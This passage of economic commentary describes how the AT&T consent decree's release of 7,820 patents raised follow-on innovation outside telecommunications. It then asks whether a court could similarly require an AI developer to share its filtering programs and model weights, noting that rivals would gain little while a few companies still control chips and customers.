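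The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared how often later inventors cited the 7,820 patents that the decree opened with how often they cited similar patents from other companies. Citations rose by about 17% in the first five years, and young, small companies accounted for most of the increase. The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Within the industry, AT&T still bought from Western Electric, so a rival with free patents had hardly anyone to sell to.

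A profits tax on AT&T could not have done this, because a start-up needed permission to use the transistor, not a share of AT&T's income. The decree also set the price at zero, so no one had to value each patent.

A court could not simply do the same with an AI developer's training set. AT&T owned its patents, but other people own most of the books and articles in a training set, so opening it would distribute their work a second time. A decree could more easily cover what the developer made itself, such as its filtering programs and the model's weights. Rivals would then avoid much of the cost of training a model, but the telecommunications result suggests that they would gain little if the same few companies still controlled access to chips and customers.
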